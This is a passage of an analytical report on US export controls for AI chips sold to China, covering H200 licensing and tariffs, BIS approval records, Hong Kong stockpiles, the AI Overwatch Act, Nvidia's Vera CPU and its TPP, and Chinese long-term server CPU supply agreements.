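Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample of its own choosing from each batch, and it checks the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and links to other chips. The tests would catch a vendor that shipped faster chips than its licence allowed, but they don't show what the buyer does with the chips afterwards.

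### How the government collects its 25%

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. If Nvidia applied to ship an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen, BIS would still apply the presumption of denial. The chip therefore has to travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff and the laboratory does its tests, and then on to China. Technopolis News describes the detour as a way for the government to collect the tariff.

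This arrangement is legally safer than the H20 deal, but a challenger could still argue that a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported is effectively an export tax.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If it declared them at their sale price when they entered the United States, the tariff came to about $600 million, compared with about $9 million at stake under the H20 deal. The tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

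### What Washington approved

US law normally keeps export licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a national-interest exception to publish BIS's records on AI chips for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868 chips in 21 applications, from a BIS summary dated 11 May.

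The approvals cover 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. The table groups the main recipients by parent company, using figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The row for other buyers shows the remainder.

| Chinese company | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | TikTok and other apps | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
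| Tencent | Messaging, games, cloud | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Short videos | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Search | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Other buyers | | 307,868 | 0 | 307,868 |
| All buyers | | 579,868 | 300,000 | 879,868 |

The figure of 75,000 appears seven times. Seven separate assessments were unlikely to produce the same number, so BIS and the other agencies probably capped how much each buyer could purchase from each vendor. ByteDance and Tencent each got two allowances because AMD's licences named their subsidiaries.

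If all the Nvidia chips were H200s and all the AMD chips were MI325Xs, their combined TPP would equal that of about 6.5 million H20s. AMD's chips would account for about 41% of that total, although they make up a third of the units.

The volume cap implies that before they could export their whole allowances, Nvidia would need to have sold about 1.16 million H200s in the United States and AMD 600,000 MI325Xs. AMD's figure looks high for a distant second in this market. Neither company reports how many of each chip it sells, so outsiders cannot check whether either complied with the cap.

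### What Beijing let in

As of 11 May 2026, BIS listed all these transactions in its tables as "Approved, not shipped". In mid-July, a US trade official told a congressional hearing that vendors had shipped only a very small quantity under the licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

By then the obstacle was China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which had to approve each purchase separately. The Information, a technology news site, reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Together, the permits might cover fewer than 200,000 chips, about a third of what BIS had approved for Nvidia alone. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

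Beijing's policy was awkward for Washington because it reserved the imported chips for training advanced models, which the US controls aim above all to slow. China's regulators seem to have judged that domestic chips were good enough to answer users' requests but that companies still needed Nvidia's to build the models.

The first significant deliveries came in August. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s. The Chinese government wanted the companies to keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware notes that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

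Nvidia meanwhile held around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. That is hard to reconcile with the certification about factory capacity, unless Nvidia made the chips before the rule or had capacity that American buyers did not want.

By early November the stockpile in Hong Kong had reached about 600,000 chips, according to two people quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had by then obtained about 10,000 each, and smaller quantities had entered mainland China through intermediaries. Because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, Beijing could still stop the chips there. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping the chips there should have required a US licence. If the estimate is right, Nvidia had moved at least as many chips to Hong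 Kong as BIS had approved by May for all of Nvidia's Chinese customers. Nvidia has described its shipments as limited.

Weak demand from Chinese companies does not explain the delay. At the end of October, a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slower but comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Buyers were apparently willing to take very large numbers of weaker chips when they could not get the H200.

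The reported deliveries have been of Nvidia's chips. AMD has said that it complies with US export law, but it has not said how many MI325Xs, if any, it has delivered.

### How many chips $2.4 billion bought

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in revenue from its licensed sales but not the number of chips sold. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university's procurement result on 21 October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $64,000 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. At that price, Nvidia's revenue would equal sales of roughly 37,000 cards.

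That estimate is probably too low. The university bought during a shortage and presumably paid a dealer's margin, while companies such as Tencent buy in bulk. The table therefore adds two lower prices. One is about 250,000 yuan, an eighth of the price of an H200 server in China a year earlier, and the other is an assumed bulk price of $25,000.

| Price used | Dollars per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion | Share of Nvidia's approvals | Share of all approvals |
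|---|---|---|---|---|
| University purchase, October 2026 | 64,000 | 37,000 | 6% | 4% |
| Server price a year earlier | 37,000 | 65,000 | 11% | 7% |
| Assumed bulk price | 25,000 | 96,000 | 17% | 11% |

Nvidia therefore probably sold between 6% and 17% of the chips that BIS had approved for it by May. The lower half of that range fits reports that several companies received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia's figure covers all licensed data-centre products in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. If some of the money was for other equipment, Nvidia sold fewer H200s.

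Nvidia cannot have recorded most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a small fraction of any plausible price. Either Nvidia had recorded the sales in another period, or most of the chips still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors. The H200 is easier to sell elsewhere than the H20 was, because Nvidia did not design it for China.

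### Why Nvidia stopped

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's restrictions had been in place all year, and Nvidia had just had its best quarter for licensed sales. The restrictions would therefore explain the halt only if the companies had used up their import permits and Beijing was refusing to issue more. That is possible, since several buyers had received nearly the same number of chips.

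Much more had changed on the American side. Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with Trump, had resigned the week before the announcement amid a scandal that also drew attention to chip smuggling. BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before the announcement. On the day itself, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, the first chair of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

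Jones's remark, the closest thing to a public reason, suggests that Nvidia considered the political risk at home greater than the value of the sales, which were small for a company of its size. The new remote-access rule cannot have forced Nvidia to stop, since it deals with data centres outside China and left in place the January policy that permitted the sales.

### The dispute over vetting

Two days later, the licence records shifted the debate to whether BIS had checked the buyers properly. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called two firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, "fake companies" and suspected fronts for smuggling. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the New York Times had reported earlier in November that the two firms had empty offices and links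 to companies under US national security sanctions. Neither firm replied to questions from CNBC.

Mast said it would be a tremendous concern "if BIS approved the sale of these chips to these firms". The committee's release refers to requests by Nvidia to rely on the firms, so their appearance in the applications does not by itself show that BIS approved them or that they received any chips. Their appearance does raise doubts about the vendors' checks. The committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low". If that includes the applications naming the two firms, the rating does little to help anyone decide which sales to investigate.

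Critics also object to approvals for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The 2026 list includes Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which deny the label or could dispute it in court. Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny".

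BIS could approve these companies without breaking its own rule. The January conditions exclude parties on the Entity List and military end users as defined in the export regulations. They do not mention the Pentagon's list, which mainly affects who can do business with the US military. According to Bloomberg Law, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences. But BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can refuse one that meets every formal condition. The critics' stronger argument is that BIS could have refused because of the companies' military ties. There is little public evidence of how it weighed those ties.

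BIS replied that several government agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information about refusals as well as approvals. Nvidia said that its shipments were legal, that the review had taken more than half a year, and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, also defended the process, pointing out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

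That ratio is weaker evidence of careful vetting than it looks, because companies that expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, and the repeated approvals of exactly 75,000 chips suggest that BIS limited quantities by formula. A quota limits how much computing power China gains, even if the checks on buyers are poor. But the stated purpose of the conditions on customers was to keep chips away from particular military users, and a quota does little to achieve that.

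### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast had already proposed the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. Congress would then have time to review the sale and could vote to block it, as it can with major arms sales.

The comparison with arms sales suggests that Congress would rarely stop a sale outright. The president can veto a resolution against an arms sale, and Congress has never blocked a sale with one. Earlier disclosure might matter more. Reuters reported in May that the US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne, but the detailed licence records came out only in November, after some of the chips had reached China. With advance notice, members of Congress could have asked about Maginfra and New Matrix before BIS decided.

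Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Attaching it to that bill matters because Congress passes a defence bill every year, while most standalone bills never reach a vote. Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that the Chinese government immediately objected to the act and to two other export-control measures that lawmakers wanted to add.

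The defence bill text that House and Senate negotiators released on 8 December 2026 includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The text reportedly also bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, which so far only BIS's licensing policy prevents. The bill has support from both parties and is expected to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. As of 9 December, it still had to go through the House Rules Committee and a final vote in each chamber, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

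## Selling server CPUs to Chinese data centres

While Beijing was holding up the H200 in the first half of 2026, Nvidia began offering Chinese companies a server CPU called Vera. US export rules don't restrict most server CPUs. AMD and Intel had sold them in China for decades, and the chip controls barely affected that business. Nvidia had much less CPU business to fall back on. Its earlier CPU, Grace, mostly went into systems with Nvidia's own GPUs, and Nvidia announced Vera as a standalone product only in March 2026.

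Nvidia could still sell some GPUs in China. In *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500. Since the orders were for more than 3 million cards, even that would mean at least 150,000. But the fast data-centre GPUs needed approval from two governments, and CPUs seemed likely to avoid most of that trouble. Reuters wrote in ARY News' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026) that selling CPUs in China "could prove less fraught".

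### What agents need from a CPU

When a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, a model running on a GPU writes a change to the program. A CPU then starts an isolated copy of the project, compiles it, runs the tests and returns the results as text, which the model reads before trying again. TechSpot lists similar jobs for Vera: running agent programs written in Python, querying databases and compiling code. GPUs are bad at this work because each instruction tends to depend on the result of the last one, which leaves little to do in parallel.

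Extra cores let an operator run more agents at once, but they do little to speed up a single agent, because its steps mostly run one after another. Nvidia argues that many cloud CPUs are designed for core count, while agents benefit more from faster threads. It claims that its Vera CPU is up to 1.8 times as fast as comparable rivals. If a task spends 60 seconds generating text and 60 seconds running tools, a CPU 1.8 times as fast would cut the tool time to 33 seconds and the whole task from 120 seconds to 93, a saving of 22%.

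Agents also tie up memory. While a tool runs, the GPU can serve other users, but the operator has to keep the agent's cache in HBM, which is scarce, move it to the CPU's memory, or delete it and process the whole prompt again later. One Vera CPU supports up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than ten times as much as an H200 GPU.

Training now uses more CPUs too, because when developers train agents by trial and error, each attempt at a coding task needs its own isolated environment. All this raised demand for server CPUs in 2026 faster than Intel and AMD could increase supply, which gave Nvidia a chance to sell its own in China and elsewhere.

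### How far CPUs are from the limits

The TPP formula applies to CPUs as well as GPUs. Server CPUs do most of their multiplication in vector units, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. According to Nvidia's specifications, Vera has 88 cores with six 128-bit vector units each. Each core can therefore multiply 768 bits' worth of numbers per clock cycle, for example 96 numbers of 8 bits or 12 of 64 bits. At an assumed clock speed of 4 GHz, which is high for a server chip, the calculation is:

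TPP = 2 × 768 bits × 88 cores × 4 billion cycles per second ÷ 1 trillion = 541

Vera's TPP is about a third of 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090. Its exact clock speed hardly matters, because it would have to run at almost 12 GHz to reach that threshold. Some Arm processors have instructions for multiplying small matrices that can double the rate, but even with those, Vera's TPP would be only about 1,080. Grace had 72 cores with four vector units each, according to ServeTheHome, so Vera's TPP is about 1.8 times Grace's at the same clock speed.

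The table compares Vera with two of the largest recent server CPUs from AMD and Intel, using their advertised base and maximum clock speeds.

| CPU | Cores | Bits multiplied per core per cycle | TPP at base clock | TPP at maximum clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 768 | – | 541 (assuming 4 GHz) |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 | 1,024 | 885 (2.25 GHz) | 1,455 (3.7 GHz) |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 8,192 | 4,194 (2.0 GHz) | 8,179 (3.9 GHz) |

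The EPYC's TPP is only 9% below 1,600 at its maximum clock, though the chip could not sustain that speed with all 192 cores busy. AMD has announced a successor, Venice, with up to 256 cores. If each core did the same amount of work per cycle, Venice would pass 1,600 at about 3.1 GHz. It would still be legal to sell, because BIS restricts a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 only if its performance density is at least 3.2. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches that density if its advanced dies total 500 square millimetres or less. CPUs devote much of their silicon to caches and control logic, and the EPYC's dies total well over 1,000 square millimetres.

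On paper, Intel's 128-core Xeon is surprisingly faster at arithmetic than the H20. Recent Xeons include Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a block in each core that multiplies small matrices. Intel says AMX performs 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle, eight times as many as the core's vector units. Reported die sizes add up to about 2,280 square millimetres, so the 128-core chip's performance density is about 1.8 at base clock. Those numbers would put it in 3A090.b at base clock and in the stricter 3A090.a above about 2.3 GHz.

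This does not prove that Intel needs a licence to sell the chip in China. Processors slow down during heavy matrix work, so the advertised clock speeds overstate the real peak. At 1.7 GHz, the Xeon's density would fall below 1.6, putting it outside both classes. The text of 3A090 covers integrated circuits in general, but its examples are GPUs, neural processors and other accelerators, not ordinary CPUs. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission does little to show whether CPUs are covered.

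Vendors initially classify their own products. Intel has long listed Xeons under 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption. Companies can usually ship these to civilian buyers in China without a licence. In 2023 BIS added 5A992.z for encryption products that also exceed the AI chip limits, so a buyer of a large Xeon would need to check whether its classification ends in .c or .z. Even if BIS treated the chip as restricted, the chip would be far below the January 2026 limits, so a vendor could seek case-by-case review.

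TPP does not measure memory, so the Xeon scores higher than the H20, even though the H20 has nearly five times the memory bandwidth and is much better at generating text.

### What still restricts a CPU sale

Most server CPUs fall under less strict entries than 3A090. One of them, 3A991.p, starts at 8 trillion operations per second, which Vera easily exceeds, but exporters don't need a licence under it to sell to an ordinary commercial buyer in China. Whether they need one depends more on the buyer and the use than on the chip. Nvidia would need a licence to sell Vera to Huawei, because Huawei is on the Entity List. Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, has been on the list since 2023, and BIS added several of its subsidiaries in March 2025. These listings also affect buyers who are not on the list, because they need a manufacturer to build their servers. Exporters also need a licence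 if they know that the CPUs are for the Chinese military.

The supercomputer rule also applies to CPUs, so a large enough purchase could fall under it. At 4 GHz, a Vera CPU can do about 8.4 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a single system with roughly 12,000 of them would meet the definition. That is about 62 of the 192-CPU racks that Nvidia announced for scientific computing in November 2026. A German climate centre has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, and a Chinese weather agency that wanted a similar machine could fall under the rule even if it bought no GPUs.

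The licence requirement that stopped the H20 in April 2025 also covered other chips with similar bandwidth and, read literally, could cover Vera. The Financial Times reported at the time that Intel had told Chinese customers a chip would need a licence if it reached a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second, an input and output bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two combined. Vera's memory bandwidth is 1,200 gigabytes a second, but its NVLink-C2C connection alone provides 1,800. Reports described the requirement as applying to AI processors, though, and BIS does not publish the letters that impose such requirements. Since Nvidia offered Vera to Chinese customers, it presumably believes that the requirement does not apply or that it can get permission.

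The export rules treat a Vera sold alone differently from one sold with GPUs. According to Nvidia's data sheet, the same connection can join Vera either to Rubin GPUs or to a second Vera. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and even Blackwell's B200 exceeds the January 2026 limits. The rules treat a board or server that contains a restricted chip much like the chip itself, so adding a CPU to a Rubin GPU doesn't make the product easier to export. A two-CPU server contains no restricted chip, and its buyer can connect it to whatever accelerators they already have. The seller's obligations depend on what the seller knows about the buyer and the planned use.

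### Nvidia's offer to Chinese customers

In June 2026, Nvidia told Chinese clients that they could begin ordering Vera and might receive it as early as August, according to three people quoted by ARY News. One large cloud company planned to order more than 300 servers with two Vera CPUs each, to test them before deciding on a proper order. One source said that Chinese clients would at first use Vera only in their overseas data centres.

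US rules rarely stop a private Chinese company from installing an American CPU in China, so they do not explain that choice well. iFeng's *抢Intel/AMD饭碗！NVIDIA通知中国客户* (2026) attributes it to the closer scrutiny that high-end American chips attract inside China, citing the H200 as an example. iFeng also says more than 300 servers were already being tested. This is probably a garbled version of a plan Reuters had reported two days earlier, since Nvidia was telling Chinese clients to expect the chip in August.

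Another of Reuters' sources doubted that the early interest would lead to large orders. Vera uses the Arm instruction set, while most data-centre software runs on the x86 processors that Intel and AMD make. Moving a program means recompiling it, replacing any parts that exist only for x86, and retesting it. The biggest Chinese buyers have experience with this. Alibaba has designed its own Arm server CPU, the Yitian 710, and Huawei's server CPUs also use Arm. The source was also concerned that Chinese companies would have to adapt systems they have built around domestic AI chips to an unfamiliar CPU, which may be harder to resolve.

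The order for 600 Vera CPUs was tiny by Nvidia's standards. SemiAnalysis put Vera's price "well north" of $20,000 before bulk discounts, so the order would cost something like $12 million. A full rack of 256 costs around $10 million, or $39,000 per CPU including memory and other hardware, and at that price 600 would cost $23 million. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in a single quarter were $2.4 billion, 100 to 200 times as much. Nvidia would have to sell about 120,000 Veras at $20,000 each to match that. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion, of which the Hopper sales were only 2%.

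A test order doesn't show how large the market could become. Nvidia expected $20 billion of Vera revenue worldwide by January 2027. A tenth of that from Chinese buyers would make Vera a serious replacement for the H200, but there is little sign so far that they are buying that much. *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (郑, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX as customers that received the chip in June. By early September, Nvidia was announcing wider shipments without disclosing volumes or customers, according to *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres* (Mitchell, 2026). It is not publicly known whether any Chinese company received Vera after August.

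Nvidia's change of leadership in November adds to the uncertainty. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new management as clearly more cautious about business in China. The halt it announced covered licensed Hopper products, not Vera, but a company worried about political risk at home might still hesitate to promote another AI product to the same customers.

### Chinese CPUs and state buyers

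Chinese companies also make server CPUs, and Beijing favours them in the parts of the market it controls directly. Hygon's processors are based on an x86 design that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. The United States put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, and AMD stopped providing newer designs, but Hygon kept developing the design it had. Its chips run x86 software, so customers can replace Intel or AMD processors without rewriting their programs.

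Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs use the Arm architecture. TSMC made the Kunpeng 920, launched in 2019 with up to 64 cores, until US rules stopped it from supplying Huawei in 2020. In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor, the Kunpeng 950, for late 2026, in 96-core and 192-core versions. Core counts don't measure the speed of each core, which matters most for agents. Chinese factories lack the most advanced production equipment, so Chinese CPUs probably use more power for the same work.

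In December 2023, a Chinese state testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" processors, all from Chinese companies. Under government procurement guidelines, agencies were to buy from this list. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the aim was to phase Intel and AMD out of government computers and servers. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the big state-owned telecoms carriers to replace foreign processors in their networks by 2027. That leaves mainly private internet companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, as potential buyers of Vera. They buy a lot of servers, but Beijing has shown with the H20 and H200 that it is willing to direct their purchases too.

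These rules put less pressure on Chinese buyers than the GPU controls do. A company that cannot get an H200 must accept much lower performance, while one that cannot get Vera can buy an EPYC or a Xeon if it is willing to wait. It can also use a Hygon or Kunpeng processor for less demanding work.

### Whether CPUs can replace GPUs

CPUs are not a practical replacement for AI chips in training large models. An H200 has about 29 times Vera's TPP, so a training run that takes 30 days on H200s would take about 880 days on the same number of Veras at the same efficiency. Finishing in 30 days would take about 29 Veras for each H200. At $20,000 each, those Veras would cost about $585,000, compared with the $25,000 to $64,000 estimated earlier for an H200. Each Vera uses up to 450 watts, so together they would draw about 19 times as much power as one H200.

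The large Xeon looks better because of its matrix units. At base clock its TPP is 84% of the A100's, and developers trained many important models on A100s. But an A100 reads memory more than twice as fast and has a much faster link to neighbouring GPUs. A cluster of Xeons would spend more time waiting for data, and it would lack most of the software developers have tuned for GPU training. Fine-tuning a small model on Xeons is reasonable. A developer without GPUs could in principle train a leading model on thousands of Xeons, but a Chinese accelerator would almost certainly be a better choice.

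Inference is more promising, at least for small models. Vera can read the weights of a model with 8 billion one-byte weights once in 0.0067 seconds, which allows up to 150 tokens a second for one user, much faster than anyone reads. A 2,000-token prompt takes about half a second at peak speed. With the 70-billion-weight model used in the earlier examples, Vera generates at most 17 tokens a second and takes about 4 seconds to process the prompt, compared with 57 tokens a second and less than one second for the H20.

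Vera falls further behind the GPUs when it serves many people. Its arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 28 simultaneous users, compared with 37 for the H20 and 295 for the H100, and it also reads the weights more slowly. A company with millions of users would therefore need many CPUs, but a bank running a small model on its own servers might not need a GPU.

Some large models suit CPUs better than their size suggests. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. At one byte per weight, the whole model fits in the memory of a single Vera but would need at least five H200s. Vera could read the active weights in about 0.031 seconds and so produce up to 32 tokens a second for one user. Serving several users at once raises total output less than usual, because their tokens need different weights and the CPU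 has to read more of them.

Chinese developers have already used this property to combine CPUs with weak GPUs. KTransformers, a program from Tsinghua University researchers and a start-up, keeps most of such a model's weights in ordinary memory and runs the calculations that involve them on the CPU. In February 2025, its developers reported running DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model at about 14 tokens a second on a server with two Xeons and one RTX 4090D, a gaming card that Nvidia had slowed down for China. The CPUs and their memory did the job of several data-centre GPUs, though only for one user at a time.

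### CPUs beside Chinese accelerators

American CPUs probably help China's AI industry most by making its accelerators more useful. The CPU that runs an agent's tools can be in a different server from the accelerator that runs its model, because the two exchange mostly short pieces of text. A cloud company could put Vera CPUs in separate racks and connect them over an ordinary network to Huawei's Ascend chips or to smuggled GPUs. The export rules measure the CPU and the accelerator separately, so TPP does not reflect what they can do together.

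Placing Vera right next to a Chinese accelerator would bring less benefit. NVLink-C2C is Nvidia's own technology, so other companies' chips would normally have to use PCIe, the standard server connection. iFeng puts PCIe at a seventh of the speed, so moving an agent's cache between the CPU's memory and the accelerator would take about seven times as long. Huawei also builds its Ascend servers around its own Kunpeng CPUs, which leaves little room for a foreign CPU in its most important systems.

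A faster CPU also helps less when the accelerator is slow. Suppose that generating text for the earlier coding task takes 120 seconds on a Chinese chip instead of 60. Vera's 1.8-fold advantage would still save 27 seconds, but that would be 15% of a 180-second task rather than 22% of a 120-second one. The benefit would be greater for tasks that are mostly tool use, and for training agents, where a shortage of CPU environments can leave expensive accelerators idle.

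The United States could try to close this gap by also restricting server CPUs. Blocking Vera alone would achieve little while Chinese companies can buy from AMD and Intel. Blocking all three vendors would slow some AI work, but it would also harm banks, shops and everyone else in China who runs a server, and it would give Hygon and Huawei a captive market for a product they can already make. The case against restricting CPUs is stronger than Nvidia's similar argument about GPUs because the restrictions would deny China a smaller AI benefit and the Chinese substitutes are easier to use.

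## Long-term CPU supply agreements and vendors' revenue from China

In mid-2026, while Nvidia was looking for its first Chinese buyers for Vera, Intel and AMD had more Chinese orders for server CPUs than they could quickly fill. They used the shortage to ask for longer commitments. Reuters reported on 23 July that both companies were signing long-term supply agreements with Chinese server customers (*Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients*, AsiaOne, 2026). Under such an agreement, the buyer commits to a volume for a year or more and the seller assures supply in return.

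Most of the agreements cover about a year, though Intel and AMD have discussed two years or longer with some customers. They typically fix the volume but not the price, and prices were rising fast. By late July, some CPUs cost over 40% more in China than in January, an average rise of about 5% a month. Some prices had jumped by more than 10% in a single month, so those jumps were either exceptional or limited to certain products. Buyers also had to wait up to six months for some Intel CPUs.

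This account comes from two unnamed people. Reuters did not name the buyers or give a total volume, and neither vendor responded to its questions, so the agreements could cover a small part of the Chinese market or most of it.

### How the contract divides the risk

Suppose a Chinese cloud company commits to buying 10,000 CPUs when they cost $10,000 each, and budgets $100 million. If the price rises 10% before delivery, the company still has to buy all 10,000 and pays $110 million. The seller would have forgone the extra $10 million under a fixed price. If the price instead falls 10%, the seller still sells every chip but receives only $90 million.

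The agreement protects a buyer only against not getting the chips, because a buyer without a contract would face the same higher price. That protection can still be worth a lot. A server with two of these CPUs and eight accelerators at $25,000 each costs $220,000. A 10% rise in CPU prices would add $2,000, less than 1%, while waiting six months for the CPUs could leave $200,000 of accelerators idle.

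The buyer's main risk is needing fewer CPUs than it promised to buy. If the cloud company needs only 7,000, it must still pay $33 million for the other 3,000 at the new price. It could try to resell them, but its competitors might also have too many CPUs by then.

If the price of each delivery follows the vendor's price list, the buyer has given up its best bargaining tool, the option to buy less. A buyer with any leverage would ask for a price cap or the right to reduce its order if prices rise too far, but Reuters mentions neither.

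### If a new control stops deliveries

The contracts are not public, but US commercial law gives some idea of what would happen if export controls blocked deliveries. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every US state, a seller generally does not breach a contract if it cannot deliver because it is obeying a government order in good faith. Chip vendors also commonly make deliveries conditional on export licences. If BIS began requiring licences for server CPUs, a Chinese buyer would therefore probably get neither the chips nor compensation, though it might recover any deposit.

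Intel and AMD would lose much less than Nvidia did on the H20, because standard Xeon and EPYC processors are sold worldwide. During a shortage, the vendors could sell them to other customers at similar prices, but if the shortage had ended, the vendors could be left with unsold chips.

Nvidia's contracts as a buyer show how such losses arise. Nvidia told investors that it could in certain cases cancel, reschedule or adjust supply agreements before placing firm orders, though changes might cost it money. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. They reached $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Most of these commitments are unrelated to China, but Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for surplus H200 stock and purchase obligations.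 A customer's commitment does little to protect a vendor from such charges if a government can cancel the sale.

The Chinese government could also stop the purchases. A buyer might then claim that the government had prevented it from meeting its commitment, but this would be hard to prove if officials had only given informal guidance, as they reportedly did with the H20. The vendor might not contest the claim anyway, because it would have little reason to sue a customer it hoped to keep, especially while other buyers were waiting for the same chips.

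### Whether the controls caused the agreements

A worldwide shortage of server CPUs explains the agreements better than the chip controls, which had been in place for nearly four years. Intel had not planned to make many more server chips, according to Converge Digest's *Intel closes 2025 flat as data center and AI revenue grows*. Customers had told it they wanted more cores per chip, not more chips, but demand jumped in the second half of 2025. In January 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, spoke of "industry-wide supply shortages" and expected supply to improve from the second quarter. CPU prices in China were still rising in July.

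Intel has also signed similar deals where export controls are not a concern. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told analysts in April that the company had signed several long-term contracts in the first quarter, including a multi-year one with Google, which as an American company does not need protection from US restrictions on China. Buyers of memory chips had already moved to longer commitments because of a memory shortage. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the CPU agreements as a kind once reserved for the parts of the market where supply was tightest.

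The terms are more consistent with a shortage than with fear of a ban. A Chinese company that expected Washington to cut off its CPU supply would want as many chips as possible immediately, because a promise of later delivery would be worth little if a ban came first.

Still, the controls may have had some influence. A company that has lost its supply of one American chip may pay more for an assured supply of another. The GPU controls could also have raised demand for CPUs, because some developers with weak GPUs run part of their models on CPUs. But companies with fewer accelerators need fewer CPUs to run beside them, so the net effect on demand is unclear.

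Better evidence that the controls played a part would be:

- Chinese customers accepting longer commitments or higher prices than similar customers elsewhere.
- Contract terms that deal with the loss of an export licence, such as refunds or faster delivery.
- Chinese companies buying many more CPUs than they install.
- A rush to sign after news of US restrictions, without any change in waiting times.

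Reuters reported none of these. Its price figures cover only China, so they cannot show whether Chinese buyers paid more than others. Until such evidence appears, it makes sense to treat the agreements as an ordinary response to a shortage that also affected Chinese customers.

### Revenue from China since 2022

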